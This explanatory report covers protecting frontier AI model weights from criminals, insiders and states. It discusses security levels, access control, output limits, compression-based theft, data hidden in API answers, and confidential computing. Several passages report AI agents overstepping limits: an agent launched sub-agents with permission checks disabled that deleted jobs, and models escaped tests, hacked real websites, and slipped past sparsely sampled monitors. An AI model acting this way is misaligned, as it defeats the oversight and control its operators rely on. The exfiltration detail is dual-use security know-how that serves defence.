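Prices are also a poor guide to what a state can do. RAND quotes $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's budget and the most expensive would exceed an OC3 attacker's. But a state with a stock of zero-days pays little to use one again. China also requires people who discover such flaws to tell the government before the software's maker, which gives the state a steady supply.

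The analysis mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign. The weights would be much harder to protect if the developer's own government might send agents or police to the data centre.

Finally, the scores describe 2024, and AI now supplies some of the skill that used to separate the classes. An OC1 budget would pay for 11 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 against AISI's simulated company network. Models other than the OpenAI ones that broke into Hugging Face have also escaped from tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked other companies, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

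In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) advised governments to expect attackers to use AI, though nobody knew exactly what it would enable or when. AI can make the attackers in each class more capable even if the headcounts and budgets that define the class stay the same. Defenders have AI too, so the scores may not all have risen, but a company that relies on the 2024 figures should check them against current AI models.

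Newer scores cover the theft of research methods. In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop where 20 experts rated human intelligence (getting information from people) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. That result doesn't transfer directly to model weights, because nobody can pass them on in conversation.

### The public record

The review by Bengio and colleagues, which runs to December 2025, reports no confirmed theft of a leading model's complete weights, and the later Fireworks AI intrusion is not a confirmed case either. But intruders have breached other organizations with strong defences, including, according to RAND, American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* says Chinese operations also breached the US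 State Department and American telecommunications companies. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related activity rose 150% in 2024. Part of that rise may come from better detection, since CrowdStrike can count only detected activity.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. The extraction could have been distillation, so the finding is compatible with there being no confirmed thefts. The public can't see everything behind the committee's report because it has a classified annex.

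Members of Congress have also questioned the companies directly. In April 2026 a group of senators sent identical letters to nine of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The senators asked for answers to nine questions by 20 May, including how each company vets staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of those can access the weights. In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents, and in the autumn Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sent his own letters to developers.

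Nationality is a weak test for insiders. The senators had some reason to ask about it, since RAND cites reports that China threatens and coerces people living abroad. But RAND's examples of insiders include Hanssen and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence because she opposed US policy in Central America. A recruiter can also pretend to work for someone else and choose a story to suit the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down. The question about vetting and monitoring is more useful because it covers everyone with access.

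Even complete and honest answers to such letters would cover only the intrusions that a company had noticed.

### Reading the silence

The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence about attackers who want money or attention than about others. Someone who steals a model for those reasons has to sell it, demand a ransom or publish it, and each is likely to leave traces. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because the leakers posted the files. If criminals or publicity seekers had often stolen leading models, some of those models would probably have surfaced by now.

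A state that wants to study a model in secret leaves no such traces, and the victim may not learn of the theft for years. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all secret thefts come to light within three years, and that each undiscovered theft has the same chance of coming to light every year. Only about a fifth would be known after one year. The record of thefts is therefore least complete for the newest models, which are most worth stealing.

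Because the record contains so little about states, a developer has to judge whether one would make the effort to attack it. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the full $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, and the US Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. A developer can therefore base its judgment on whether its model would be among such a state's 100 most attractive targets.

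A state would probably spend $10 million to steal a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues write that stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage, and even if the true figure is only months, $10 million is little compared with the cost of training. Developers of leading models should therefore plan for OC4, and for OC3 immediately, since insiders and criminals don't need a state's backing. The case for OC5 is less certain because even the most capable states mount only a handful of such operations, and an AI model would compete with targets such as foreign weapons programmes. A company whose model is no better than what anyone can download has little reason to plan for OC4 or OC5.

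Developers choosing which attackers to plan for also have to allow for the time it takes to build defenses. Some of the measures against states may take years to put in place, and by then the developer will be guarding a more capable model. RAND recommends getting one security level working well before paying for the next, but a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones.

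## Securing weights against criminals and insiders

A company that wants to keep out criminal groups and disloyal staff is aiming for SL3, which includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Most of RAND's SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as two-step logins, regular software updates, a record of who opened sensitive files and basic training for new employees. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard products, since a home-made security tool is more likely to add flaws than to fix them.

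SL2 starts to protect the weights themselves. They stay on servers, never on laptops, and travel only through encrypted channels. Staff need something like a physical security key to do anything sensitive with them. The company also brings in outsiders to review its defences, rewards people who report flaws and keeps qualified staff on call at all hours. RAND's chief concern at this level is incomplete coverage, since a strict password policy does little good if one old email system is exempt from it.

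At SL3, a company has to assume that an attacker already has access or abilities it didn't expect. The attacker may be an employee, may have a zero-day, or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Fixing known flaws isn't enough against such an attacker, so RAND focuses on shrinking the attack surface, the places where an attack could start. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that if an attacker keeps trying, the attack surface itself is the weakness and any particular bug is "just a detail". RAND also wants two independent layers of security, so that one mistake doesn't expose the weights.

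### From 40 entries to 262 controls

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 has about 40 entries, on top of about 65 for the two lower levels. Many are only a phrase, such as "insider threat program". In August 2026 RAND proposed a much more detailed version, with 262 controls. It adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

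The scope seems to have changed little. The new controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, compared with about 30 for a company planning for criminals and insiders under the 2024 study. The earlier benchmark already included a related NIST standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information. The new version mostly adds precision, so a security team can assign each control to a named person and an auditor can check whether that person has done the work.

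A long list is risky because a company can finish the 200 easiest items and feel nearly safe. RAND warned in 2024 that a very prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organization's particular needs.

RAND designed the 262 controls for companies to adopt gradually within 6 to 12 months. A company starting from nothing would have to complete about five to ten a week. Two years earlier, RAND had named seven priorities, including centralising the weights, reducing the number of people with access and running insider threat programmes. It found that none was widely used, although companies could have achieved all seven within a year.

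Some measures depend on others, which suggests an order for adopting them. In a 2024 study, RAND calls centralising the weights a prerequisite for many other kinds of control, since a company can't restrict or monitor a copy it doesn't know about.

### Finding the copies and cutting access

A large developer may not know how many copies of a model it has. Training runs save the model at intervals in case of a crash, engineers make compressed versions, teams leave old experiments on shared disks, and backup systems duplicate all of it. A search by digital fingerprint finds exact duplicates, but any further training changes the fingerprint, so the security team also has to look for every file of the right size and format. The team then deletes the copies nobody needs, moves the rest to a few dedicated machines, and records an owner and an expiry date for each one it keeps.

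Limiting and registering copies of the weights stops a thief who would otherwise find a copy somewhere less well defended than the main store. Researchers can no longer keep a model beside their own machines, so they have to load it over a network. Loading 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or under three minutes at 100 gigabits a second. Signs that the system is failing include a scan that finds 15 copies when the register lists 12, or a storage bill that rises with no new project to explain it.

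Anyone who steals the login to an account with access to the remaining copies can reach them too. If each account independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a company with 500 such accounts has a 99% chance of at least one compromise that year, while a company with 20 has an 18% chance. A separate guide from RAND recommends granting access by role and privilege, so that a person's job determines what they can open.

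Access is safer still if it expires. Anthropic makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses a report the company published that month. A thief who hijacks a session then has at most an hour to use it. Expiring logins interrupt researchers' work, and the problem is worst for overnight jobs that don't have their own identity. Security staff can also spot when the access list is out of date, because it will contain people who have changed teams and temporary exceptions that are a year old.

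The number of programs with access needs to be cut in the same way. The blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody was logging that employee's AI use. The company found out only because the jobs disappeared. Copying a file would have left much less to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from running without permission checks. It also lets only approved programs run, which keeps out much of the software an intruder would bring.

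### Using a model without being able to copy it

Most people who work with a model don't need a copy of its weights, so RAND recommends that authorized users reach them only through a software interface that makes copying hard. A researcher sends the interface a question or a training job, and it reads the weights and returns only the result. The interface should offer a few simple functions and contain as little outside code as possible, because a flaw in it could expose the weights.

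With such an interface, neither a disloyal employee nor an outsider who has taken over an honest employee's laptop can simply copy the file. This is probably the measure researchers will like least. Someone who studies how a model works inside may want to read the numbers in one layer, change them and run the model again. The interface can offer functions for that, but each one enlarges the attack surface, and a function that returns any internal number on request would let a patient user rebuild the file piece by piece. Limiting how much each person can take out slows this down. Two warning signs are a direct read of the weights by anything other than the approved program and a "debug mode" that more and more teams use every day.

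The riskiest actions, such as moving a copy of the weights or changing the interface, should require permission from more than one person, so that a thief who bribes or tricks one employee still needs a second. RAND includes multiparty authorization at SL3, and Anthropic made two-party authorization part of its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to secure weights against non-state attackers.

A rule requiring a second person's approval is weaker if the thief can choose that person. A friend on the same team may approve out of trust, and a busy manager may approve everything. The rule works better if the system picks an approver from another team and shows them exactly what the request will do. Approval records will show when the rule has become a formality, for example when one person approves hundreds of requests a month, most of them within seconds, and never refuses any.

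### Closing the exits and watching the doors

A thief who reaches the weights still has to send them somewhere. Many company machines can contact any address on the internet unless a rule forbids it. Developers can instead block outbound traffic by default, so that the machines holding weights can contact only the few addresses on a list. Malware then can't contact its operator for instructions, and the thief can't send a copy of the weights to an address that isn't on the list. Developers can also cap the volume of outbound traffic, which matters even more against states.

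The same block would have contained some of Anthropic's own models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Blocking outbound connections disrupts researchers' work almost immediately, because they constantly download code libraries and data. The company can keep checked copies of popular libraries inside its own network, but somebody has to maintain them, and a researcher who needs an unusual library will have to wait. People under deadline then ask for exceptions. One dangerous exception is permission to contact an entire cloud storage service, because a thief can rent space there too. Some blocked requests in the log are healthy, but a list of permitted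 addresses that only grows is a warning sign.

Monitoring catches attacks that get past the barriers. RAND's SL3 benchmark combines automatic alerts for unusual behaviour with regular human review and frequent checks of each machine against a known clean setup. It also includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake weights file. Honest employees have no reason to open a decoy, so almost every alert from one is worth investigating, unlike alerts from most other alarms.

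A monitor's coverage of traffic matters as much as its ability to recognize bad actions. Anthropic uses AI models to review its internal traffic, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the sampling rates. The company checks one kind of traffic in full, others at 25% or 5%, and one broad category at 0.2%. All the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in the 0.2% category, according to the blog post. At that rate, even a monitor that recognized every bad action would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of ten. It would take about 350 bad actions for that chance to reach 50%.

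A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate Anthropic's models, along with the record of what the filters would have caught. Both stayed off for eleven months, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later used another model to check every message the contractors had sent. Staff read the 62 worrying conversations that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

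A log with no alerts in it looks the same whether nothing has happened or the alarm is switched off. An easy precaution is to send a harmless daily test message that should trigger the alarm, and to investigate if it doesn't.

### Insiders

Some insiders need the access they misuse, so barriers alone can't stop them. In an insider programme, security staff, lawyers and the personnel department usually work together to notice trouble earlier. They check people before hiring, look into unusual behaviour and close accounts on the day someone leaves. RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes training, a way for staff to report security risks, and telling employees that the company monitors what they do with the weights. This warning reveals little and may deter someone who is merely tempted.

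Monitoring employees can reduce trust. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, two of whom are planning a theft, and its monitoring flags 90% of thieves and 2% of honest people. It will flag about 20 honest employees and one or two thieves, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If the company treats a flag as proof, it will drive away good researchers and teach the rest to hide their mistakes. This error rate is tolerable if a flag only prompts a check of a few records. If a year passes without anyone reporting a lost laptop or a strange approach from a recruiter, employees are probably afraid to report such things or don't know whom to tell.

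Contractors need as much attention as employees. The Next Web reports that the vendors that supplied Anthropic's raters did their own vetting, and that many could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled person seeking help with a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026. RAND calls this technique candidate placement, and a company that vets only its own employees is still vulnerable to it.

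Company promises also differ most from RAND's definition on insiders, whom SL3 should stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but the company excludes "sophisticated insiders" and the most skilled state hackers, and says that no frontier developer is yet secure against them. An earlier version of its policy defined sophisticated insiders as anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who could request access for a limited time, which would include many of the people best placed to steal a model.

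Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI models. Counting the models as insiders makes sense after the episode with the deleted jobs, because an agent with an employee's permissions can do whatever the employee can, and do it faster.

### Hiring people to break in

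A company that has taken all these measures won't know whether they work until it tests them. RAND includes outside reviews at SL2. At SL3 it calls for an elite, well-funded external team with access to the designs and code, and instructions to attack the weights and the login systems. The team should also start some attacks from an ordinary employee's account to test what an insider could do. Other testers try to get into the buildings.

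Giving the testers so much help saves money. A criminal group may have months to learn how a system works, and testers who had to work it out for themselves would produce fewer findings for the same fee. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.

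Tests take up the time of the engineers who run the systems, and occasionally break something that researchers are using. Acting on the results is a greater burden. If the same weakness turns up two years running, the company is paying for reports without improving its security. A test that finds nothing should also raise questions, usually about what the contract excluded from testing.

### One fine-tuning job

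To see how the controls work together, suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a 2-terabyte model on 20,000 medical conversations and save five versions along the way.

| Stage | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The researcher copies the file into a project folder | The researcher names the model in a request, and a training service loads it from the central store |
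| Approval | None | Someone from another team reads the code and approves it |
| Running the job | The machine downloads libraries that morning and can contact any address | The machine uses checked libraries and can contact only the store and the logging system |
| Following progress | The researcher opens the weights directly | The researcher sees error rates and sample answers |
| Saving results | Five more copies go into a folder that 40 colleagues can read | Five registered versions stay in the store, and four expire after 30 days |
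| Record | A 2-terabyte read, which a theft would also produce | A read that matches a request, an approval and a job |

Without the controls, the project leaves six copies, totaling 12 terabytes, accessible to 41 people. A criminal who tricks any of them into revealing a password can steal the finished model, and the log will show only a colleague opening a shared folder. With the controls, logging in also requires a physical key. An attacker who gets past that can only submit a request, which will be read by someone who doesn't know the requester.

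A dishonest researcher has a better chance of stealing the weights. They could hide a few lines in the training code that write the weights into the progress reports, and a tired approver might miss them. But the reports would then be thousands of times their normal size, which a simple size limit would catch. The people who maintain the training service are harder to guard against because they could change the limit. Any change to the service should therefore also need a second person's approval, and very few people should be able to make these changes.

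Honest researchers lose time mostly by waiting for approval. If each approval takes two hours and a project needs three runs a week, the researcher waits six hours a week. Approving the code once for a two-week project, with a new review only when the code changes, would remove most of that wait. The researcher can also find bugs on a small model first. RAND's research environment covers work on large trained models but not research on smaller ones, so early experiments can stay quick. Nobody has published good figures for the total loss, but Anthropic has built prototype workspaces to measure how much productivity would fall under much stricter isolation.

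### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, somebody outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were using its models without permission. The company confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers rate and correct a model's answers, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. The flaw gave them an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model. They used the key to run models unrelated to their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview.

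The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that the contractors took no weights, reached no customer data and did not get into the company's core networks. thezvi agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely and worries more that someone may have collected the model's answers for distillation.

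Centralising the weights and blocking outbound traffic would have made no difference, because the contractors used the model through an interface that was working as designed. They did not obtain the weights, which is some evidence for giving people access only through an interface. The weak point was detection. Anthropic took 90 minutes to respond once it knew, but it took weeks to find out, and did so only because an outsider spoke up.

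Several SL3 measures could have shortened those weeks. A key restricted to one contractor, one project and a list of permitted models would have failed or raised an alarm the first time someone tried another model. RAND's limit on how many queries one set of credentials can make would have caught heavy use but missed a handful of curious questions. A decoy key on the platform might have exposed the flaw as soon as anyone tried to use it. Checking where requests come from, another control on Anthropic's list, would probably have helped less, since the contractors were working through the vendors' own environment. A review of which existing keys could reach Mythos Preview, done when Anthropic made the model available inside the company, might have prevented access by this route altogether.

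Red teams could also have found the flaw if their contract had let them start from a contractor's account. Such tests can easily leave out vendors, and attackers know this. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that reached the model by guessing its online location. This may or may not be the same incident. A breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, had revealed to the group how Anthropic named its earlier models. The hackers who breached Mercor had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised, and had allegedly taken about 4 terabytes of data.

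RAND recommends that a supplier's security be as good as the developer's own. A labelling firm with thousands of temporary workers may not be able to afford that. The developer can instead limit what could be stolen from the firm by issuing access keys that expire at the end of a shift and work only for the models in that day's tasks.

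## Building defences against the most capable states

A state can attack a model in ways that few criminals have the resources for. It may recruit an employee who has passed every background check, tamper with a chip before it reaches the data centre, or hold dozens of zero-days. In 2017 RAND found that the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer discovered it.

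At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to enforce a company's most important security rules. The company has to enforce them with devices that nobody can reprogram remotely.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

The company moves the weights to a protected setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, with a few tightly controlled connections to everything else. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't offer this. At the stricter SL5, the company either cuts the weights off from outside networks completely or seals them inside special hardware.

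| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Separate machines with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof modules |
| Output | A hardware cap, for example 5% of the weights' size per year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by all routes together |
| Hardware | An audit of the source code in every device | Made in-house or recommended by highly trusted sources, with mathematical proof that key parts work correctly |
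| Software | Only reviewed and approved programs | Written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Buildings | Guards and digital checks that stop even two people acting together; no phones or laptops near the weights | Several armed guards at all times, nobody alone with the system, frequent searches for tampering |
| Staff | Close monitoring of people with direct access, and occasional integrity tests | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material |
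| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

Some of these entries require a great deal of work that isn't obvious. RAND singles out network cards and AI chips as large gaps in hardware auditing. It also thinks popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so many outside packages, so a company might have to build its own. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have personally dealt with state hackers.

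One simple measure is to require at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of changes to the code that handles the weights. This prevents a thief who takes over two employees' computers overnight from using one to propose a malicious change and the other to approve it before anyone wakes up.

RAND calls a security layer independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, four independent layers would cut the chance of success to about 6%, and eight to 0.4%. But if there is also a 5% chance that one corrupt administrator can switch off all eight, the attacker's overall chance of success is still above 5%. Extra layers therefore add little security unless different people and different suppliers control them.

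The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would slow research. Some insisted that the number of people authorized to access the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. At SL5, security also takes priority over keeping the service running. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault, and if they lose an encryption key, the data is permanently lost.

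### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

An output limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights in a given time, even if nobody notices an intruder. A company can enforce it with something as basic as a slow cable.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the compression factor times the rate:

time = size ÷ (compression factor × rate)

A 2-terabyte file leaving at 1 megabyte per second takes 23 days. If the thief first shrinks it tenfold, it takes 2.3 days.

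| Output limit | Full 2-terabyte file | Shrunk tenfold | Shrunk a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 231 days | 23 days |
| 3.2 kilobytes per second (5% of the file per year) | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |

The last row is RAND's example of an SL4 limit. At that rate, a thief who shrinks the model tenfold still needs two years to steal it, by which time it will probably be out of date. Shrinking it a hundredfold cuts the time to ten weeks.

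RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month allows 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of this file, which is looser than the SL4 limit. However, it also covers disks and paper documents, and several people have to review and approve each removal. Because the limit is fixed, it also becomes a smaller share of the file as models grow.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Who is right depends largely on how much a thief can compress the model's weights and how much data has to leave the system anyway.

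### How small a thief can make the file

Developers already compress models, usually by two to four times, to make them cheaper to run. They stop there because the compressed model has to run fast. A thief can compress the model further, accepting a file that is useless until they spend time restoring it.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a model's weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times and later restored "with minimal trade-offs". Their evidence is much better for the lower end of that range. A small model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% on a test of general knowledge before compression, and 54.9% after being compressed about 14-fold and restored. At about 28-fold it scored 48.4%. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at a little over tenfold, though they spent far less effort on restoring it.

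They also shrank a model with 70 billion weights 160-fold and found that its numbers stayed close to the originals, but they did not fully test what it could still do. Larger models may be easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal. In 2024, RAND advised assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which now looks like a sensible minimum. RAND also warned that a quarter of a model might be dangerous by itself, since many large models consist of partly separate "experts".

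Brown and colleagues then tested three defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. The gain was only 3% to 10%, so a theft that took 100 days would take at most about 110.
- They changed the weights at intervals in a way that left the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer at little cost. Recovering a whole model proved much harder.
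- They hid a watermark in the weights that recorded when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could read it without error after further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust. It does not prevent theft, but if somebody finds a stolen copy, the company could use the watermark to identify which data centre it came from. If a state keeps the stolen model on a classified network, outsiders may never find a copy.

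### Why customers set a floor

An output limit can't be lower than the legitimate output. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text service receives ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, a day. With 100 million users, 3 terabytes leave the company every day, more than the 2-terabyte file. If the limit were set at that level, a thief who could use all the capacity would get the file out in 16 hours.

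In practice the thief can't use all of it, because the company can inspect outgoing traffic and block whatever doesn't look like an answer. The thief then has to hide the data inside ordinary answers to accounts under their control. Brown and colleagues allow up to 200,000 such accounts, with a tenth of each answer available for hidden data. Their example is a 3.6-terabyte model, about the size they assume for GPT-4. Their formula gives these times:

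| What the average user receives each day | Full file | Shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These results depend heavily on the assumed number of accounts and chance of detection. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, even the shrunken file would take 51 years to extract as text. The 188-day theft succeeds about 83% of the time if the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing it each day, but only about 15% of the time if that chance is 1%.

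Images and video are the bigger problem, and Brown and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Many services use separate models to produce speech and pictures. If those models run on different machines, the machines that hold the language model need to send out only text, and the company can cap their outgoing data accordingly.

A data limit can also apply to each machine instead of each data centre. Under RAND's limit of 5% of the model's size per year, a machine with a 2-terabyte model could send out about 274 megabytes a day, enough for roughly 9,000 people to read ten pages each. A service with 100 million daily users would need about 11,000 such machines. A thief who controlled twenty of them could copy a different 5% of the model from each and have all of it within a year. Per-machine limits therefore help only if a single flaw doesn't give a thief control of every machine at once.

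The limit is much easier to meet if the model is used only inside the company. If 2,000 employees each read ten pages a day, they need 60 megabytes, well under the 274 allowed in RAND's example. AI agents that work all day produce far more text, but much of it is intermediate reasoning that nobody outside the protected machines needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests removing this reasoning before the answers leave those machines.

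### How confidential computing works

Output limits slow a thief who already has the file. Confidential computing is meant to keep an intruder who has taken over the machine from getting a usable file. It creates an isolated area in the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system can't read.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it checks its basic software and uses the key to sign a record of what it is and what it is running, a step called attestation. The model's owner checks the record and, if it is right, sends the encrypted weights. The chip decrypts them inside the isolated area, runs the model there and sends back the answer. The cloud company's staff, or a hacker with full control of the operating system, should see only encrypted traffic.

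Confidential computing protects weights only if the company sets it up for that purpose. RAND requires the key that encrypts the weights to be generated inside the isolated area and never to leave it. The area may run only audited and signed code, and that code may output only the model's response. RAND also requires protection against physical attack, which confidential computing on AI chips did not offer in 2024.

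RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists to rank priorities for AI security in 2026, and placed confidential computing fourth in importance. It still leaves several gaps.

The most serious weakness is in the memory next to the processor. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the weights are stored there unencrypted, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would be far too slow. Access rules keep other software out, but someone who attaches a probe to the hardware can get around them. Criminals rarely get the chance to do this, but a state might if it can place a technician in the data centre.

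Jain and colleagues also point out that the protection covers links between chips within a group, at most one full rack in Nvidia's newest system, but not the ordinary network between racks. One unprotected machine in a larger cluster is enough to defeat the protection. Thiergart and colleagues add that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the neighbouring general-purpose processor, and that current systems can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

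Confidential computing does not help if the approved code is itself malicious, or if customers copy the model through its answers. It also adds 10% to 20% to response times, according to figures that Jain and colleagues cite. They say that most companies run their models without it, which seems a mistake for a leading model. Exploiting its gaps mostly requires physical access or great skill, whereas intruders with administrator rights on a server are common, and confidential computing works best against them.

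### Sealed modules and scrambled memory

A secure weight module would close more of the gaps. Gekker and colleagues describe it as specialized, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse, and their experts ranked it eighth in importance. The idea comes from hardware security modules, sealed devices that banks and internet authorities use to hold their most valuable encryption keys. These devices use a key on request but never reveal it.

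RAND proposed the same for models in 2024. The module would answer questions and allow limited fine-tuning, but its circuits would have no function for sending out the weights, so nobody, including the administrators, could copy them. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals because it leaves so little to attack and doesn't depend on people following rules.

RAND knew of no working example. Building one is hard because a frontier model is billions of times larger than a typical key, which is a few hundred bytes long. The model also runs across many chips that constantly exchange data, so the modules would have to exchange data at full speed without leaking anything. Engineers also have to decide how a company can load the same model into more modules when demand rises, since a thief could use any function that copies weights. Fine-tuning might also leak the weights gradually.

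Companies could start using Jain and colleagues' software, CloakLM, sooner. It scatters a model's weights around the chip's memory so that a thief who copies the memory gets a jumble. It loads the layers in random order and spreads each one over unconnected blocks of memory. It also fills the spare capacity on the link between the chip and the rest of the machine with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over the link.

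The researchers tested CloakLM against versions of two known attacks. In the first, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. They simulated the second attack, which eavesdrops on data as it travels to the chip, on a small model that sorts items into two groups. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

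CloakLM's measured overhead was small, with no measurable difference to the speed of answers. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, or 35.5 seconds longer for the largest model tested, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip. Overall performance stayed stable with one reshuffle every 1,500 steps but got worse with more frequent reshuffles.

These tests used models of up to 30 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. CloakLM also assumes that the machine running the model is trustworthy. An intruder who controls the operating system can read the map of where everything is, and a capable state would try to gain that control. The weights also remain unencrypted, so someone may find a way to piece them together. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder and can't make it impossible. CloakLM makes sense as a low-overhead addition to confidential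 computing, which is weakest against people who read the memory directly, but it can't replace isolation.

### A standard for work that has to start early

The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

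The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, built on the same NIST catalogue that RAND used for its 262 controls at SL3. The draft's list is shorter because it covers only the work that takes longest to prepare. To reach SL5, a company would also need most of the controls from existing high-security standards.

Facilities come first because the protection is hard to add to a finished building. The rooms follow American rules for places that handle classified intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding against radio signals, since a spy outside can learn something from a computer's faint emissions. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

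Hardware takes years too. If a company wants AI chips that block access by the host machine, encrypt traffic between chips and resist tampering, the chipmaker has to design in those features before production starts. A company that asks later has to wait for a future generation of chips. Someone who alters a chip in the factory could bypass every other protection on it. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to inspect parts for counterfeits and tampering, and to extend security requirements to their suppliers' suppliers.

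The workforce takes a long time to build because vetting is slow and the most trusted people have to be in place before the rooms can open. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Staff at the top two levels are interviewed, as are their references. Those at the highest level are also rechecked every 13 months and face restrictions after they leave the company. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must always be accompanied by at least one other person.

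Inside these areas, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building. Colleagues have to test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave, so researchers can't type commands into it directly. Quicker experiments take place in the surrounding network, which is also cut off from the outside. To copy a model to another site, someone has to carry an encrypted disk there. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and ask other specialists for ideas.

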